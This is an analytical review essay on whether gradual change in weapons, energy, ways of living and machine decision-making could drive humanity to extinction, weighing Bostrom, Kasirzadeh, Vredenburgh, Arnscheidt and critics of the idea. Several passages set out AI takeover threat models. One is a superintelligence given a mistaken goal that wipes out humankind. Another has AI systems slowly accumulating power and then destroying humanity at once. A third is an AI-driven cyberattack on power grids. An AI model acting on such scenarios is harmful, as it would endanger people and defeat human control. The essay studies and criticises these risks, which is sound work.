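# Whether humanity is drifting toward self-caused extinction through gradual technological and social change

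## What gradual self-caused extinction means and how the argument runs

Gradual self-caused extinction is the end of the human species through its own activities over decades or centuries, without a single disaster or decision causing it. Familiar accounts of human extinction centre on one event, such as an asteroid impact or a nuclear war, but this one centres on trends: armies acquire more destructive weapons, economies use more energy, people change how they live and how many children they have, and machines take over more decisions. Some writers fear that such changes, though each looked harmless at the time, could together kill everyone. Critics mainly reply either that the danger is overstated, because slow change seldom kills off a whole species, or that dangerous trends correct themselves, because the harm they do provokes a response.

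### Extinction, collapse and existential catastrophe

People discussing this subject often conflate three outcomes that need different evidence. Extinction is the death of every human being. Collapse is a large and lasting loss of population, institutions or technology that leaves survivors. An existential catastrophe is either extinction or a permanent loss of most of humanity's potential, so the term also covers futures in which billions of people live on.

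The Black Death shows why evidence of collapse is not evidence of extinction. In *Existential Risk and Global Catastrophic Risk*, a review for the United Nations disaster-risk office, Sundaram and Mani (2025) count it among the very few events in which at least a tenth of the world's population may have died. The survivors rebuilt, and the population is now far larger than before the plague, which if anything suggests that humanity can recover from very large losses.

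Collapse leads to extinction only if something kills the survivors. Sundaram and Mani describe a scheme by the risk researchers Tonn and Stiefel that makes this step explicit. Their illustration begins with the destruction of the world's oil resources. Food and health systems fail, and the population falls fast through starvation and uncontrolled disease. Civilization and its technological base then collapse, and the remaining people live in separate enclaves. In the last stage, the few who are left cannot adapt, and natural disasters kill them. Proof that losing oil would cause mass famine would support only the early stages of this sequence. Extinction depends on what happens later in the enclaves, and there is much less evidence about that.

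An existential catastrophe also need not involve extinction. Bostrom (2002), in *Existential Risks*, the paper that introduced the term "existential risk", defined it as a risk whose bad outcome would "annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential". One of his examples is a religious or ecological world government that permanently halts technological progress and has surveillance good enough to make revolt hopeless, a scenario in which nobody need die. Bostrom also wrote that it would be "misguided" to put the probability of existential disaster below 25 percent, but that figure covers many outcomes, most of them sudden and some with survivors, so it is not an estimate of the probability of extinction, let alone slow extinction.

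Under his wording, if humans died out but some worthwhile machine successor carried on, Earth-originating intelligent life would have survived, and the event might not count as an existential catastrophe. Later authors, including Kasirzadeh (2024) in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, usually write "humanity" instead, which makes any human extinction an existential catastrophe.

Humanity could also go extinct without society collapsing first. If people had too few children for long enough, the population could shrink toward zero while courts, hospitals and power stations kept working for most of the decline. Working institutions are therefore weak evidence that humanity is safe from this kind of extinction.

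An existential catastrophe can happen in two ways. On the decisive path, one large, abrupt event causes it. The philosopher Toby Ord includes this in his definition of the term by requiring "a single decisive event". On the accumulative path, which Kasirzadeh describes for AI, smaller disruptions wear down a society's resilience, meaning its capacity to absorb a shock and recover, until an ordinary shock causes an irreversible collapse.

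Gradual extinction is a slightly broader idea than the accumulative path, because a species could die out through low birth rates without a final shock. It also fits poorly with how the field sometimes defines risk. Sundaram and Mani complain that a standard definition of catastrophic biological risk is "biassed towards suddenness". Some of their Cambridge colleagues have asked whether a slow-acting, transmissible chronic disease could ever count as such a risk.

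### The five premises

The drift argument holds that many small changes could lead gradually to human extinction. Set out in full, it has five premises:

1. Warfare, energy, ways of living and control systems are changing in a sustained direction.
2. Each step looks harmless or beneficial to those who take it.
3. The effects add up or reinforce one another.
4. Nothing reverses them in time.
5. The end point is extinction, not merely damage.

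In premise 1, "ways of living" includes family size, work, physical activity and the everyday use of technology. "Control systems" are the arrangements through which a society makes and carries out decisions, and the relevant change is that machines do more of this and people less. The changes must be "sustained" because a fluctuation, such as a thirty-year rise followed by a thirty-year fall, would not support the rest of the argument.

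Premise 2 explains how a species that wants to live could cause its own extinction. If people saw each step as dangerous, they would have a reason to refuse it. The premise concerns how each step looks to the people taking it, so it can be true even if bystanders protest. A step may still do a small harm that nobody notices, or a harm that falls on somebody else.

Premise 3 has a weak and a strong form. In the weak form, the effects simply add up, with each increment doing about as much harm as the one before. The strong form is worse because the effects reinforce one another, each making the next more damaging or more likely. But effects in the four domains can also offset each other. For example, fewer births now plausibly mean fewer people using energy later. The combined risk from the four trends may therefore be smaller than the sum of their separate risks.

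"In time", in premise 4, means before lock-in, the point after which nobody is willing to do what undoing the change would require. A society may well notice its mistake after that point and still not reverse it. Premise 5 returns to the distinction between collapse and extinction, since premises 1 to 4 could all be true of a world that ends up poorer, less populated and more violent but still has people in it.

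The argument succeeds only if all five premises are true. A reader who gave each one an 80 percent chance, assuming the earlier ones were true, would give the whole set about 33 percent. The standard of proof also depends on whether the conclusion is that drift *could* end in extinction or that it *will*. Premises 4 and 5 need only some real probability of being true to support "could", but they must be likely to support "will", which is far harder to show. Writers on the subject do not always make clear which they mean.

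The two replies attack different premises. The "overstated" reply denies premise 3 or premise 5. A critic who denies premise 3 thinks the harms stay separate or cancel out. A critic who denies premise 5 can accept that harm builds up over a long time but think it would not kill everyone. Such a critic might argue, as The Conversation does, that humans have the largest geographic range of any mammal and number in the billions, so losing 99 percent of them would still leave tens of millions alive.

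Critics who call the trend self-correcting deny premise 4. A trend is self-correcting if the harm it does causes responses that slow, stop or reverse it. These critics can accept that the trend would be fatal if it continued, but they doubt that it will.

A critic can accept premises 1 and 2 and still make both replies, but different evidence would weaken each. Proof that governments are slow and incompetent would weaken the case for self-correction but not the point that humans live nearly everywhere. Accepting premise 2 also makes self-correction harder to defend, because people respond to harm they can see, and the drift argument is about harm that stays hard to see until late.

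### From Butler to Bostrom

The idea that humanity could die out from natural causes, without divine involvement or later rebirth, is only about two centuries old. Beard and Torres (2024), in *Ripples on the Great Sea of Life*, a history of the study of existential risk, point out that most naturalists rejected the idea that species could go extinct until the French zoologist Georges Cuvier showed that bones from Siberia and North America belonged to mammoths and mastodons. Many people also saw humans as separate from nature until Darwin. One of the earliest fictional accounts of human extinction, Jean-Baptiste Cousin de Grainville's 1805 novel *The Last Man*, describes a slow decline in population through infertility.

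Samuel Butler, later known as a novelist, brought technology into the argument in June 1863 with a letter to a newspaper in Christchurch, New Zealand, signed Cellarius. The letter, *Darwin Among the Machines*, treated machinery as a new kingdom of life that was developing far faster than plants or animals, with human use acting as natural selection. Butler thought the danger lay in routine. "Day by day we are becoming more subservient to them", he wrote, as more people spent their working lives tending and improving machines. They did so out of pride and self-interest, which is very nearly what premise 2 claims.

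The letter is partly a joke (Butler looks forward to a fertile union between two steam engines), but it contains an early version of premise 4. Butler urged his readers to destroy every machine at once, and added that if this was impossible, it would prove that "the mischief is already done". The letter lacks premise 5, because Butler expected people to survive as domestic animals. They would be well treated and "probably better off" than before, since the machines would still need them for maintenance and reproduction. In modern terms, he was describing a loss of control and perhaps an existential catastrophe, but not extinction.

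Kasirzadeh traces concern about machines from Butler, through the mathematicians Alan Turing and Norbert Wiener, to Bostrom's writing on superintelligence. Turing and Wiener worried about machines taking control or pursuing the wrong purposes. Butler's machines gain ground a little every day, but the danger had become abrupt by the time Bostrom described a superintelligence that wipes out humankind because its makers gave it a mistaken goal.

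The atomic bomb made self-caused extinction a subject for scientists as well as novelists. In 1946 Albert Einstein became chair of a new committee of atomic scientists. According to *Einstein's Postwar Campaign to Save the World from Nuclear Destruction*, from Teaching Social Studies, the committee's first appeal for funds carried his warning that the atom had changed everything except "our modes of thinking", and that the world would therefore "drift toward unparalleled catastrophe". Einstein thought politics was drifting, but the catastrophe itself would be a war, which is a sudden event. His warning shows that a slow trend can be dangerous because it makes a sudden disaster more likely.

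The manifesto that Einstein, Bertrand Russell and other scientists issued in 1955 reversed this, describing an abrupt cause and gradual dying. Beard and Torres quote its warning that a war with hydrogen bombs might end the human race, with a death "sudden only for a minority" and slow disease for the rest. Other postwar writers, including William Vogt and Fairfield Osborn, wrote books about population growth, soil erosion and pollution. Beard and Torres count these among the earliest long studies of civilizational collapse, though they also find them full of racial prejudice. In a 1958 pamphlet, the American critic Lewis Mumford combined both kinds of fear, warning of "wanton extermination or biological degradation".

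Bostrom's 2002 paper gave the slow ending a category of its own, though the category is narrower than its name suggests. He sorted existential disasters into four kinds:

- **Bangs:** intelligent life dies out in a relatively sudden disaster, whether accidental or deliberate.
- **Crunches:** human life continues, but something permanently prevents it from developing into "posthumanity", a civilization far beyond present human abilities.
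- **Shrieks:** humanity does reach posthumanity, but in a form that achieves only a small part of the good it could have achieved.
- **Whimpers:** posthumanity begins well enough but then evolves, "gradually but irrevocably", until little or nothing that people value is left.

A whimper is therefore not the slow death of the human species. Bostrom's main example, sketched in eleven steps in an appendix, concerns uploads (minds copied from brains into computers) and machine intelligences. Such beings could reproduce almost instantly, so they would evolve much faster than humans. Some would spend part of their resources on what Bostrom calls hobbies, activities that people value but that bring no competitive return. Rivals that spent everything on growth would outgrow these hobbyists. The hobbyists would die out unless property rights held almost perfectly, in which case they would keep what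 they owned but shrink as a share of the whole.

Bostrom thought the only escape was coordination at the highest level, through a single agent, perhaps a democratic world government, that could tax the pure competitors. This would have to happen early, because the process might be impossible to halt once it started. His reasoning closely parallels premises 3 and 4, and the hobbyists' disappearance resembles premise 5, but his scenario is set in a world that doesn't exist yet. His other whimper, slow conquest by an alien civilization, isn't self-caused.

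He did briefly consider such slow routes to the extinction of ordinary humans as biodiversity loss, the build-up of air pollution and the "gradual loss of human fertility", but he left them out because they seemed too unlikely to cause a global terminal disaster. He gave no estimates for them. As a result, his scheme has no category for a gradual dying-out of people like us, which is too slow to be a bang and, without a posthuman civilization, can't be a whimper.

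### Writers who join the domains

None of the writers in this history defends all five premises across all four domains. The drift argument combines claims by different people, several of whom would reject its conclusion. Three later authors come closer to making the full argument.

The Austrian zoologist Konrad Lorenz had the broadest list before this century. His *Civilized Man's Eight Deadly Sins* includes overpopulation, the devastation of the environment, the blind pursuit of technology and nuclear arms. In the chapter "Man's Race Against Himself," Lorenz (1973) argued that commercial competition destroys what is good for humanity as a whole. Kirkus Reviews described the sins as wrong cultural turns, made possible because cultural selection lacks the "built-in controls" of biological evolution. This is a general reason to believe premise 4, and a more interesting one than a complaint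 about bad governments. But the eight sins don't include energy supply or the transfer of decisions to machines as separate items. The reviewers also described outcomes less severe than premise 5. A 1974 notice reprinted in American Scientist (2012) described ecological, environmental and social crises, and Kirkus described a degraded human type.

In *The life and death of the human species*, the evolutionary biologist Henry Gee thinks that humans may well be extinct in another 10,000 years. He starts from the fact that population growth is slowing for the first time in more than 10,000 years, and he bases his case much more on population than on weapons or machines.

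The argument closest in structure is from Ed Ayres, an environmental writer who worked at the Worldwatch Institute. His book *Defying Dystopia* (2018) combines three destructive forces, which are the growth of the military-industrial complex, industrial waste from multinational corporations, and the "unseen, cumulative impacts" of hundreds of everyday technologies that people use for comfort and entertainment. Ayres suspects that the third will finally tip the balance. In his account, satellite navigation weakens the sense of direction, engines weaken legs and lungs, and devices that think for their owners weaken memory and foresight, until people are too distracted and feeble "to regain control of our destiny in time".

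That covers premises 1 to 3 and much of premise 4. It also links the domains, because in his account everyday technologies weaken people's ability to deal with the weapons and the waste. The evidence in his opening chapter is uneven. The physiological claims can at least be tested, but the step from a hiker's shrunken hippocampus to a civilization that cannot govern itself rests mostly on anecdote. He fears the ruin of civilization, but he expects some people to survive it. The book's subtitle is *Going on with the Human Journey After Technology Fails Us*, and much of its advice is for those survivors.

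## The view that small disruptions accumulate until civilization fails

Ayres relied mostly on anecdote to explain how many small harms could cause a civilization to fail. Kasirzadeh, of Carnegie Mellon University, explains this much more precisely, though only for harms that involve AI. Other researchers describe similar processes in food, trade, energy and warfare. Their work makes premise 3 of the drift argument, that effects add up or reinforce one another, considerably more plausible. It supports premise 5 less, because most of these researchers set out to explain how a civilization could collapse, and few discuss how everyone would then die.

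### From local failures to collapse

Kasirzadeh's accumulative hypothesis is that existential risks from AI result from "the build-up of a series of smaller, lower-severity disruptions", which wear down resilience "until a triggering event causes unrecoverable collapse". She compares the process to greenhouse gas emissions, which each seem minor but together can change the climate irreversibly.

Her accumulative hypothesis ends in a permanent collapse, which would be an existential catastrophe but could leave survivors. It does not mention extinction, whereas the rival, decisive hypothesis, as she words it, has an abrupt event lead either to human extinction or to an unrecoverable decline in humanity's potential. She also allows a weaker reading, in which the accumulated harm is catastrophic but not existential. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (October 2026) uses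 the term even more modestly, for risk that develops through people's repeated everyday use of AI, and places it alongside existential risk rather than treating it as a path to existential catastrophe.

The process begins with a local disturbance, such as a software bug in one AI model, which might cause failures in other systems that depend on it. The effects then spread through links between systems, much as a small trading error can set off a chain of automated responses in a financial market. Kasirzadeh expects ordinary AI systems to spread harm only through particular clusters of institutions, whereas a superintelligence could affect almost everything at once.

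The harm can also grow as it spreads. One AI system may build on another's faulty output and make the error worse, or an effect may feed back into its own cause. For example, a government watches its citizens more closely, they resist, and the government responds with more surveillance, which weakens democratic institutions further. As damage from several sources builds up, the system loses some of its capacity to correct itself. Kasirzadeh draws this as a zigzag line, with partial recoveries but an overall trend toward greater fragility, until a shock that a healthy society would have survived pushes the system past a threshold.

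Arnscheidt, Beard and colleagues (2025), in *Systemic contributions to global catastrophic risk*, compare this kind of change to a ball resting in a valley. A shock knocks the ball up the slope, and if the valley is deep, the ball rolls back. Accumulated damage makes the valley shallower, until a fairly small shock sends the ball over the ridge into another valley, which may be just as hard to escape.

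The best real example is probably a banking crisis. In *AI Survival Stories, Types of Risk, and the Precautionary Principle*, the philosopher Kate Vredenburgh (2025) describes how decades of deregulation led banks to hold less cash in reserve. A bank that ran short could borrow from another, so the shortages did not cause failures that might have led to stricter rules. The system seemed sound until reserves fell below a certain level, and then one shock could bring down many banks. This is good evidence that resilience can decline without anyone correcting the problem. But banking crises have not ended civilization, and central banks have since adopted stress tests, which check how banks would cope with a sudden shock.

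### The "perfect storm" of 2040

Kasirzadeh illustrates her hypothesis with a thought experiment set in 2040, when AI assistants and internet-connected devices run much of daily life. She calls it the "perfect storm MISTER", after the initials of the harms involved: manipulation, insecurity, surveillance and erosion of trust, economic destabilization, and rights infringement. She gives evidence for some of the scenario's background conditions and assumes others.

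| Harm | What she supposes by 2040 | What she cites for it |
|---|---|---|
| Manipulation | Deepfakes and personalized propaganda make rational public debate nearly impossible | Research on deepfakes and on recommender systems that influence their users |
| Insecurity | Networks of hijacked devices attack power grids, and small laboratories use AI to develop deadlier pathogens | A 2022 study of whether AI could help design toxic compounds similar to the nerve agent VX |
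| Surveillance and erosion of trust | Mass surveillance is almost universal, including in democracies | Governments' use of spyware against opposition politicians in Greece and civil society groups in Poland, and research on self-censorship |
| Economic destabilization | Automation has eliminated nearly 40 percent of pre-2025 jobs, and the richest 0.1 percent control over 70 percent of global wealth | No source for either figure |
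| Rights infringement | Privacy breaches are routine, and people avoid expressing dissent | No separate evidence, since this follows from the surveillance |

The evidence is strongest for surveillance, because some governments have already done what she describes on a smaller scale. The evidence for insecurity does not quite fit the claim. VX is a poison that cannot reproduce, so the possibility of designing similar compounds is weak evidence that a small laboratory could make a more infectious disease.

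The catastrophe itself begins with an AI-driven cyberattack on power grids across three continents. Billions of people lose electricity. Already unstable financial markets collapse, and protests and riots follow. Years of disinformation have left people too distrustful to cooperate in restoring order. AI errors that used to be minor now disrupt healthcare and communications. Governments are too busy with their own crises to organize a global response, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

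Kasirzadeh cites research on cascading failures in power grids and automated markets, which makes the first steps more credible, though not on the scale of three continents. She cites nothing for the steps from riots to failed cooperation to war. That is reasonable in a thought experiment, but the evidence supports the separate parts of her scenario much better than the links between them.

The trigger is also larger than the hypothesis requires. A modest shock is supposed to be enough once society has become fragile, but an attack that blacked out much of three continents would be a disaster for any society. To show that the earlier erosion mattered, the scenario would have to be compared with the same attack on a society that had not eroded. People there would presumably restore order sooner, because they would trust their institutions and one another more. Accumulation is supposed to explain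 the difference between the two outcomes, but the scenario gives only a rough idea of how large that difference would be.

Even at the end of the story, she describes irreversible collapse only as a real possibility. She gives no death toll, and nothing in the scenario kills the survivors.

### Why a halt in AI progress might not be enough

Vredenburgh uses the distinction between the two paths to criticize an argument about how humanity might survive AI. In *AI Survival Stories* (2025), the philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne examine an argument with two premises, that AI systems will become extremely powerful and that extremely powerful AI systems will destroy humanity. Humanity survives if either premise is false, and the philosophers describe four ways this could happen. Scientific barriers could keep AI from becoming powerful enough (a "technical plateau"), or people could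 ban further development (a "cultural plateau"). If powerful systems arrive, they might share human values, or people might be able to detect and disable the dangerous ones.

Vredenburgh objects that a technical plateau would protect humanity only against decisive risks. AI systems that stopped improving could still spread through politics, the economy and the armed forces, and weaken them all. Cappelen and colleagues think an accident is more likely than careful reflection to persuade people to ban powerful AI. Vredenburgh doubts that this would happen in time, because an interconnected system can absorb shocks without a serious accident until it is close to its tipping point, as the banks did. She recommends testing how well social systems would withstand shocks, but says researchers still have to develop ways to do so.

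Her other argument concerns the precautionary principle, which is roughly that decision-makers should avoid policies with a significant chance of very serious harm. The principle would probably permit any single decision to deploy another AI system, because each one adds very little risk and may bring a large benefit. But the whole series of decisions might be dangerous enough for the principle to forbid it. The principle doesn't specify whether to assess each decision or the whole series, and Vredenburgh expects politicians to assess each decision separately, given how they have handled climate change. If she is right, even leaders who sincerely tried to be cautious could approve every step toward a disaster, which is a strong argument for premise 4.

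In their reply, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne accept much of this as a description of politics but not as a criticism of the principle. A decision-maker who applied it properly would take into account that this year's deployment makes next year's more likely and harder to undo. Total risk would also cross the forbidden threshold at some point, even if nobody could say exactly when. This answer works for an ideal decision-maker, but a real one would need some idea of where the threshold was, which they admit is difficult to know in practice.

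They also say that their model already covers slow disasters because it spans very long periods. If fairly weak AI systems caused extinction over hundreds of years, then those systems were powerful enough to destroy humanity, and there was never a technical plateau in the sense they intended. This keeps the model consistent but makes a plateau much harder to recognize, since people could not conclude that they had reached one merely because AI had stopped improving.

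This exchange comes closer to describing extinction than Kasirzadeh's scenario does. Vredenburgh counts extinction or near-extinction among the possible results of accumulative risk, along with severe losses of autonomy or well-being, but her banking example ends in none of these. Cappelen and colleagues suggest that AI systems might slowly accumulate power "and only then destroy humanity all at once". The extinction would then come from an abrupt attack, which the slow accumulation of power only made possible.

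### How a small shock can do great damage

The same reasoning applies outside AI. Liu, Lauta and Maas (2024), in *Governing Boring Apocalypses*, argue that people who study existential risk pay too much attention to spectacular events and too little to the condition of the societies those events would strike. They borrow a formula from disaster research:

Risk = hazard × vulnerability × exposure

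The hazard is the external source of danger, vulnerability is a weakness that makes people more likely to succumb to it, and exposure is the extent to which the two come into contact. An earthquake, for instance, is a hazard. It becomes a risk to a city only if the buildings or institutions there cannot withstand it (vulnerability) and the city stands in an earthquake zone (exposure). Liu and colleagues give no numbers for these quantities, so the formula is more a way of organizing the problem than a means of calculating anything. Their main point is that because the terms are multiplied, a minor hazard can create a large risk if vulnerability and exposure are high enough.

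Some vulnerabilities exist because nobody has built a defence, such as a system for deflecting asteroids. Others are by-products of useful activity. Farmers around the world rely on the same few staple crops, for example, so an engineered crop disease could do far more damage than it would to a more varied food supply. People may also accept a danger they know about. After Hurricane Katrina, the US government spent billions of dollars rebuilding New Orleans even though the city would remain unsafe. Liu and colleagues use the case to show that people often do not put survival first, though they do not criticize residents who wanted to stay. Their point weakens the hope that a society will deal with a danger once it knows about it.

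Their evidence for "boring apocalypses", their term for these slow and indirect routes to disaster, comes mostly from studies of past civilizations, some of which fell after fairly small shocks. They suggest that conditions that once led to limited collapses might now create an existential risk because formerly separate civilizations have merged, but this is conjecture. They don't think vulnerability alone can destroy a society, since something always has to set off the failure. Manheim goes slightly further in *The Fragile World Hypothesis* (2020) and proposes that a certain type of complexity makes societies so fragile that the fragility itself can be a source of existential risk.

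Arnscheidt and colleagues build on this approach to explain where the risk of a global catastrophe comes from. They define a global catastrophe roughly as the death of at least 10 percent of the world's population. They keep hazards and vulnerability, treat exposure as part of vulnerability, and add amplification and latent risk. Amplification is the process by which a hazard causes much more damage than its direct impact. In March 2021, for example, a single container ship blocked the Suez Canal and cost billions of dollars in lost trade. Latent risk lies dormant until circumstances change. If governments cooled the planet by spraying particles into the upper atmosphere, for example, they would create a risk of very rapid warming that would stay dormant unless the spraying suddenly stopped.

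They also argue that the world has become more vulnerable, for three reasons:

- Countries are more closely connected. The number of air passengers, for example, doubled from two billion to four billion a year between 2000 and 2019, which helps diseases spread.
- The world has lost diversity. A small number of grains, companies and countries dominate food production, so there are fewer alternatives if one of them fails.
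- People depend on technology that no individual fully understands, and they often lose the older skills and equipment that could replace it.

All three changes have brought large benefits, and Arnscheidt and colleagues think they probably help the world cope with small shocks. But the changes also make large failures worse. They continue because companies and states gain from efficiency in the short term, while the harm from lower resilience falls on everyone. This fits premise 2 well, since each step benefits whoever takes it. The framework describes how risk arises, but Arnscheidt and colleagues do not estimate how far resilience has fallen or how close the world is to a threshold.

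### Fourteen traps

In *Evolution of the polycrisis*, Søgaard Jørgensen, Jansen and colleagues (2024) tried to list the slow dangers and work out how they affect one another. They started from the biological idea of an evolutionary trap, in which an animal's normally useful behaviour becomes harmful because its surroundings have changed. Seabirds, for example, eat floating plastic because they cannot tell it from food. The researchers asked whether industrial societies might be making a similar mistake in the Anthropocene, the current period, in which human activity is changing the whole planet.

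The researchers worked at the Stockholm Resilience Centre between 2020 and 2022. In a questionnaire, 28 members of staff named 61 processes that shape the present course of the world. After a series of seminars, ten of the researchers proposed possible traps in writing, and participants in two half-day workshops combined and checked the proposals. Each trap had to have grown out of something that was useful at first. It also had to show signs of harming human well-being worldwide, or be hypothesized to do so later. Finally, it needed a mechanism that made escape harder once the trap had closed.

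The result was a list of 14 traps in three groups:

- Global traps: oversimplified production systems, the pursuit of growth at the expense of well-being, ecological overshoot, international division, and contagion.
- Technology traps: infrastructure lock-in, chemical pollution, "existential technology" such as nuclear weapons, automation that no longer serves human needs, and misinformation.
- Structural traps: short-term thinking, overconsumption, disconnection from nature, and the loss of local social ties.

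The list is unusually close to the drift argument. It includes items from all four domains: nuclear weapons, fossil fuel infrastructure, ways of living and automation. It does not include falling birth rates. A trap must begin as something useful, which resembles premise 2, and must be hard to escape, which resembles premise 4.

Søgaard Jørgensen and colleagues judged that 12 of the 14 traps could already have closed, meaning the mechanisms that make them hard to escape are active. They were less sure about four of these, which might still be at an earlier stage where the harm is mostly hidden. Ten of the 14 were growing. Existential technology was not clearly growing, because the number of nuclear-armed states had risen slightly while the number of warheads had fallen.

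Three of the authors then assessed how each trap affects each of the others, across 182 pairs. They found that one trap made the other worse in 83 pairs and weakened it in only six. (The paper gives a total of 87 effects, but these two figures add up to 89.) For example, the loss of local social ties and growing political polarization can make misinformation worse, and may also deepen international division by making governments less able to compromise. International division, short-term thinking, overconsumption and automation each made eight other traps worse.

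This supports the claim that slow dangers reinforce one another, but less strongly than it first appears to. The numbers are the judgments of three people, and amplification was a more likely finding because every item on the list is a danger. The assessment mostly left out the things most likely to dampen these dangers, such as cheaper renewable energy or disarmament treaties, because they could not be items of their own. It is better evidence that the traps tend to make each other worse than that the world as a whole is getting worse. Søgaard Jørgensen and colleagues describe it as a first step, not a conclusive result.

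They also measure harm to well-being, including hunger, illness and conflict, and do not estimate the chance of extinction. Only the existential technology trap directly concerns humanity's ability to exterminate itself. Its main example is nuclear weapons, which would do most of their damage suddenly. The other traps might increase the chance of a nuclear war, but the study contains no evidence that those traps could kill everyone without one.

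### Objections to the accumulative account

Kasirzadeh considers the objection that her model is too complex to be useful, since it may be impossible to track and predict the combined effects of many small disruptions. She replies that the complexity is an advantage because it reflects how the world works, and that governments can use the model to decide what to monitor. She proposes a network of bodies that would each watch one sector and share data about emerging patterns, much as financial regulators look for risks to the whole banking system.

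This is a good argument for building such a network, but it does not show that the network would work. Kasirzadeh leaves open how to set the thresholds and which early warning signs to look for. Arnscheidt and colleagues note that warning signals for tipping points have often explained past changes better than they have predicted new ones. Even if the accumulative hypothesis is true, governments might still have little idea of when to act.

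Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, makes a different criticism, arguing that Kasirzadeh includes only feedback that reinforces risks, so that society slides toward catastrophe "without meaningful opposition". He thinks people would interpret what was happening to them, organize and fight over it, and that this could slow or redirect the process.

That is a little unfair, since Kasirzadeh allows for partial recoveries and says that the capacity for self-correction declines, which implies that it once existed. But opposition in her account nearly always fails or makes matters worse. Resistance to surveillance leads to more surveillance, and protests after the blackouts add to the chaos. Governments consider a universal basic income for people who have lost their jobs, but political constraints and corporate resistance to higher taxes prevent it from working. Any of these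 outcomes is possible, but her scenario depends on all of them happening, and she does not explain why they should. Arnscheidt and colleagues admit that their own framework has a related weakness, since a focus on systems can obscure the role of human agency.

### From global collapse to extinction

The most serious objection Kasirzadeh answers is that civilizations have collapsed before without humanity dying out or being unable to recover. She replies that the modern world is far more tightly connected than any past civilization. COVID-19 began in one region and quickly disrupted economies, supply chains and daily life almost everywhere. A collapse today could spread the same way.

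Arnscheidt and colleagues repeat a thought experiment that helps assess this reply. Suppose 100 ladders are leaning against a wall, and someone ties them all together. Each ladder is now much less likely to fall, but if one does fall, they all will. Global connections work similarly. A country with a bad harvest can import food, which prevents many local disasters, but a large enough failure can spread to every country that would otherwise have helped.

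Kasirzadeh's reply therefore answers part of the objection. Past collapses were regional, so they are weak evidence about what would happen if every region failed together, with no outside help. But the reply explains only how far a collapse could spread. It does not show that the collapse would be permanent, let alone that it would kill everyone. COVID-19 is a poor example to support either claim, because it disrupted nearly the whole world without causing a global collapse.

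An argument for extinction needs a further stage, in which the survivors die out. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (October 2026) likewise separates extinction from civilizational collapse and holds that extinction requires its own analysis. Arnscheidt and colleagues describe that stage more fully than the other writers here. They define global collapse as a rapid change after which the world system can no longer meet most people's basic material needs. They then use the idea of latent risk to ask what might happen to the survivors.

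Survivors might be unable to rebuild after a collapse. Plentiful energy helped drive the industrial revolution, but people have already used up most of the fossil fuels that are easy to reach. But survivors could take metal from ruined cities, which would be easier than mining it. Even if they never industrialized again, that would not be extinction, since people lived without industry for most of history.

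The other, more direct danger is that without industrial farming, the population would fall much further and the remaining groups might lose contact with one another. They would then face some of the same pressures as other rare species. Below a certain size, a population can enter a self-reinforcing decline that ends in extinction. Arnscheidt and colleagues suggest that for humans, this minimum size may depend on how many people it takes to cooperate effectively, in which case it could be much higher than genetics alone would require. A catastrophe could therefore lead to extinction without making the Earth uninhabitable.

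This is a possible route from accumulated damage to extinction, and it resembles the sequence of collapse and isolated enclaves that Tonn and Stiefel proposed. It better supports the claim that drift could end in extinction than the claim that it will. Arnscheidt and colleagues don't give a figure for the minimum population or estimate how likely survivors would be to fall below it. They call all reasoning about life after a collapse "necessarily speculative" and write that complete human extinction "remains a high bar".

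## The view that slow change cannot easily kill everyone

Critics of premise 5 of the drift argument point out that extinction requires everyone to die, including the last few thousand people. Those people would probably live far from cities, produce their own food and depend very little on whatever had failed. The critics think slow change is particularly unlikely to reach them.

### Numbers, distance and time

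In *Extinction of the human species*, ÓhÉigeartaigh (2025) reviews the research on what could kill everyone. He writes that a catastrophe would have to eliminate virtually all humans, across the wide range of environments where they live, and leave any survivors unable to feed themselves or have children. People would also have to fail to understand and respond to the threat.

The size of the human population makes the first condition hard to meet. In the Scientific American article *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* (2025), Michael Vermeer of the RAND Corporation, a US research organization, notes that a disease that killed 99.99 percent of people would leave more than 800,000 alive. If it killed all but one person in a million, about 8,000 would remain. Real epidemics have been far less deadly. ÓhÉigeartaigh cites an estimate that diseases carried by European colonists killed 90 percent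 of the indigenous population of the Americas, a catastrophe that the population nonetheless survived.

He is even more sceptical that slow environmental decline could cause extinction. Pollution, soil erosion, deforestation and resource depletion may make civilization considerably less resilient, he writes, but "a direct link to full extinction appears implausible". He also cites a review by Kareiva and Carranza, who expected civilization to survive biodiversity loss except in unlikely circumstances, such as a loss of 90 percent.

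Slowness probably helps the critics' case. A slow process gives people time to adapt, for example by moving or changing what they eat. It also tends to affect some groups much more than others. The trends in the drift argument occur mostly in industrial societies, so they have the least direct effect on subsistence farmers and isolated peoples, who use little energy and leave few decisions to machines. These groups might suffer badly if industrial societies failed, but they would not need to relearn how to live without industry.

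However, some slow trends could reach everyone. A long-lasting poison could spread through the whole atmosphere, or low birth rates could spread to every culture. *Human Extinction A Demographic Perspective* (2025) extrapolates a recent five-year fall in the number of young children per adult and arrives at extinction in 2394. Five years is a weak basis for a forecast of more than three centuries, but living in many different places would not protect humanity if births fell in all of them.

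The long survival of humans and their relatives also offers only limited reassurance. ÓhÉigeartaigh reports an estimate, based on the record of the genus *Homo*, that natural hazards have less than a 1 in 870,000 chance of causing human extinction in any given year. The estimate is of little use for judging dangers that people create. The risk researcher Seth Baum adds that it may not even hold for natural hazards today, because people now depend on fragile global systems, unlike earlier humans.

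### What Ord means by a "decisive event"

Ord requires an existential catastrophe to be a single decisive event, which might seem to rule out the accumulative path. In a passage Kasirzadeh quotes from a chapter in the United Nations' 2020 *Human Development Report*, Ord says he is using "the usual sense of catastrophe", which excludes a combination of events that is merely "bad in sum". He adds that a true existential catastrophe must be the decisive moment of human history, "the point where we failed".

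This is a definition. To show that a series of smaller events cannot destroy humanity's potential, Ord would need evidence, but in this passage he appeals only to the normal meaning of the word "catastrophe". Humanity would be extinct whether it died out over five centuries or in an afternoon, so a critic cannot use the definition to refute premise 5.

Ord's own examples also suggest that "decisive" need not mean sudden. A post by the research group Convergence Analysis collects passages on this point from his book *The Precipice* (2020), where he defines an existential catastrophe more simply as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. When he discusses climate change, he worries less that humanity will die out this century than that it will make a later disaster unavoidable. His estimates for the next hundred years include any catastrophe that becomes irreversible in that period,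 even if the effects come later. He would also count a permanent decision to give up technological progress as an existential catastrophe, if humanity could otherwise have achieved far more.

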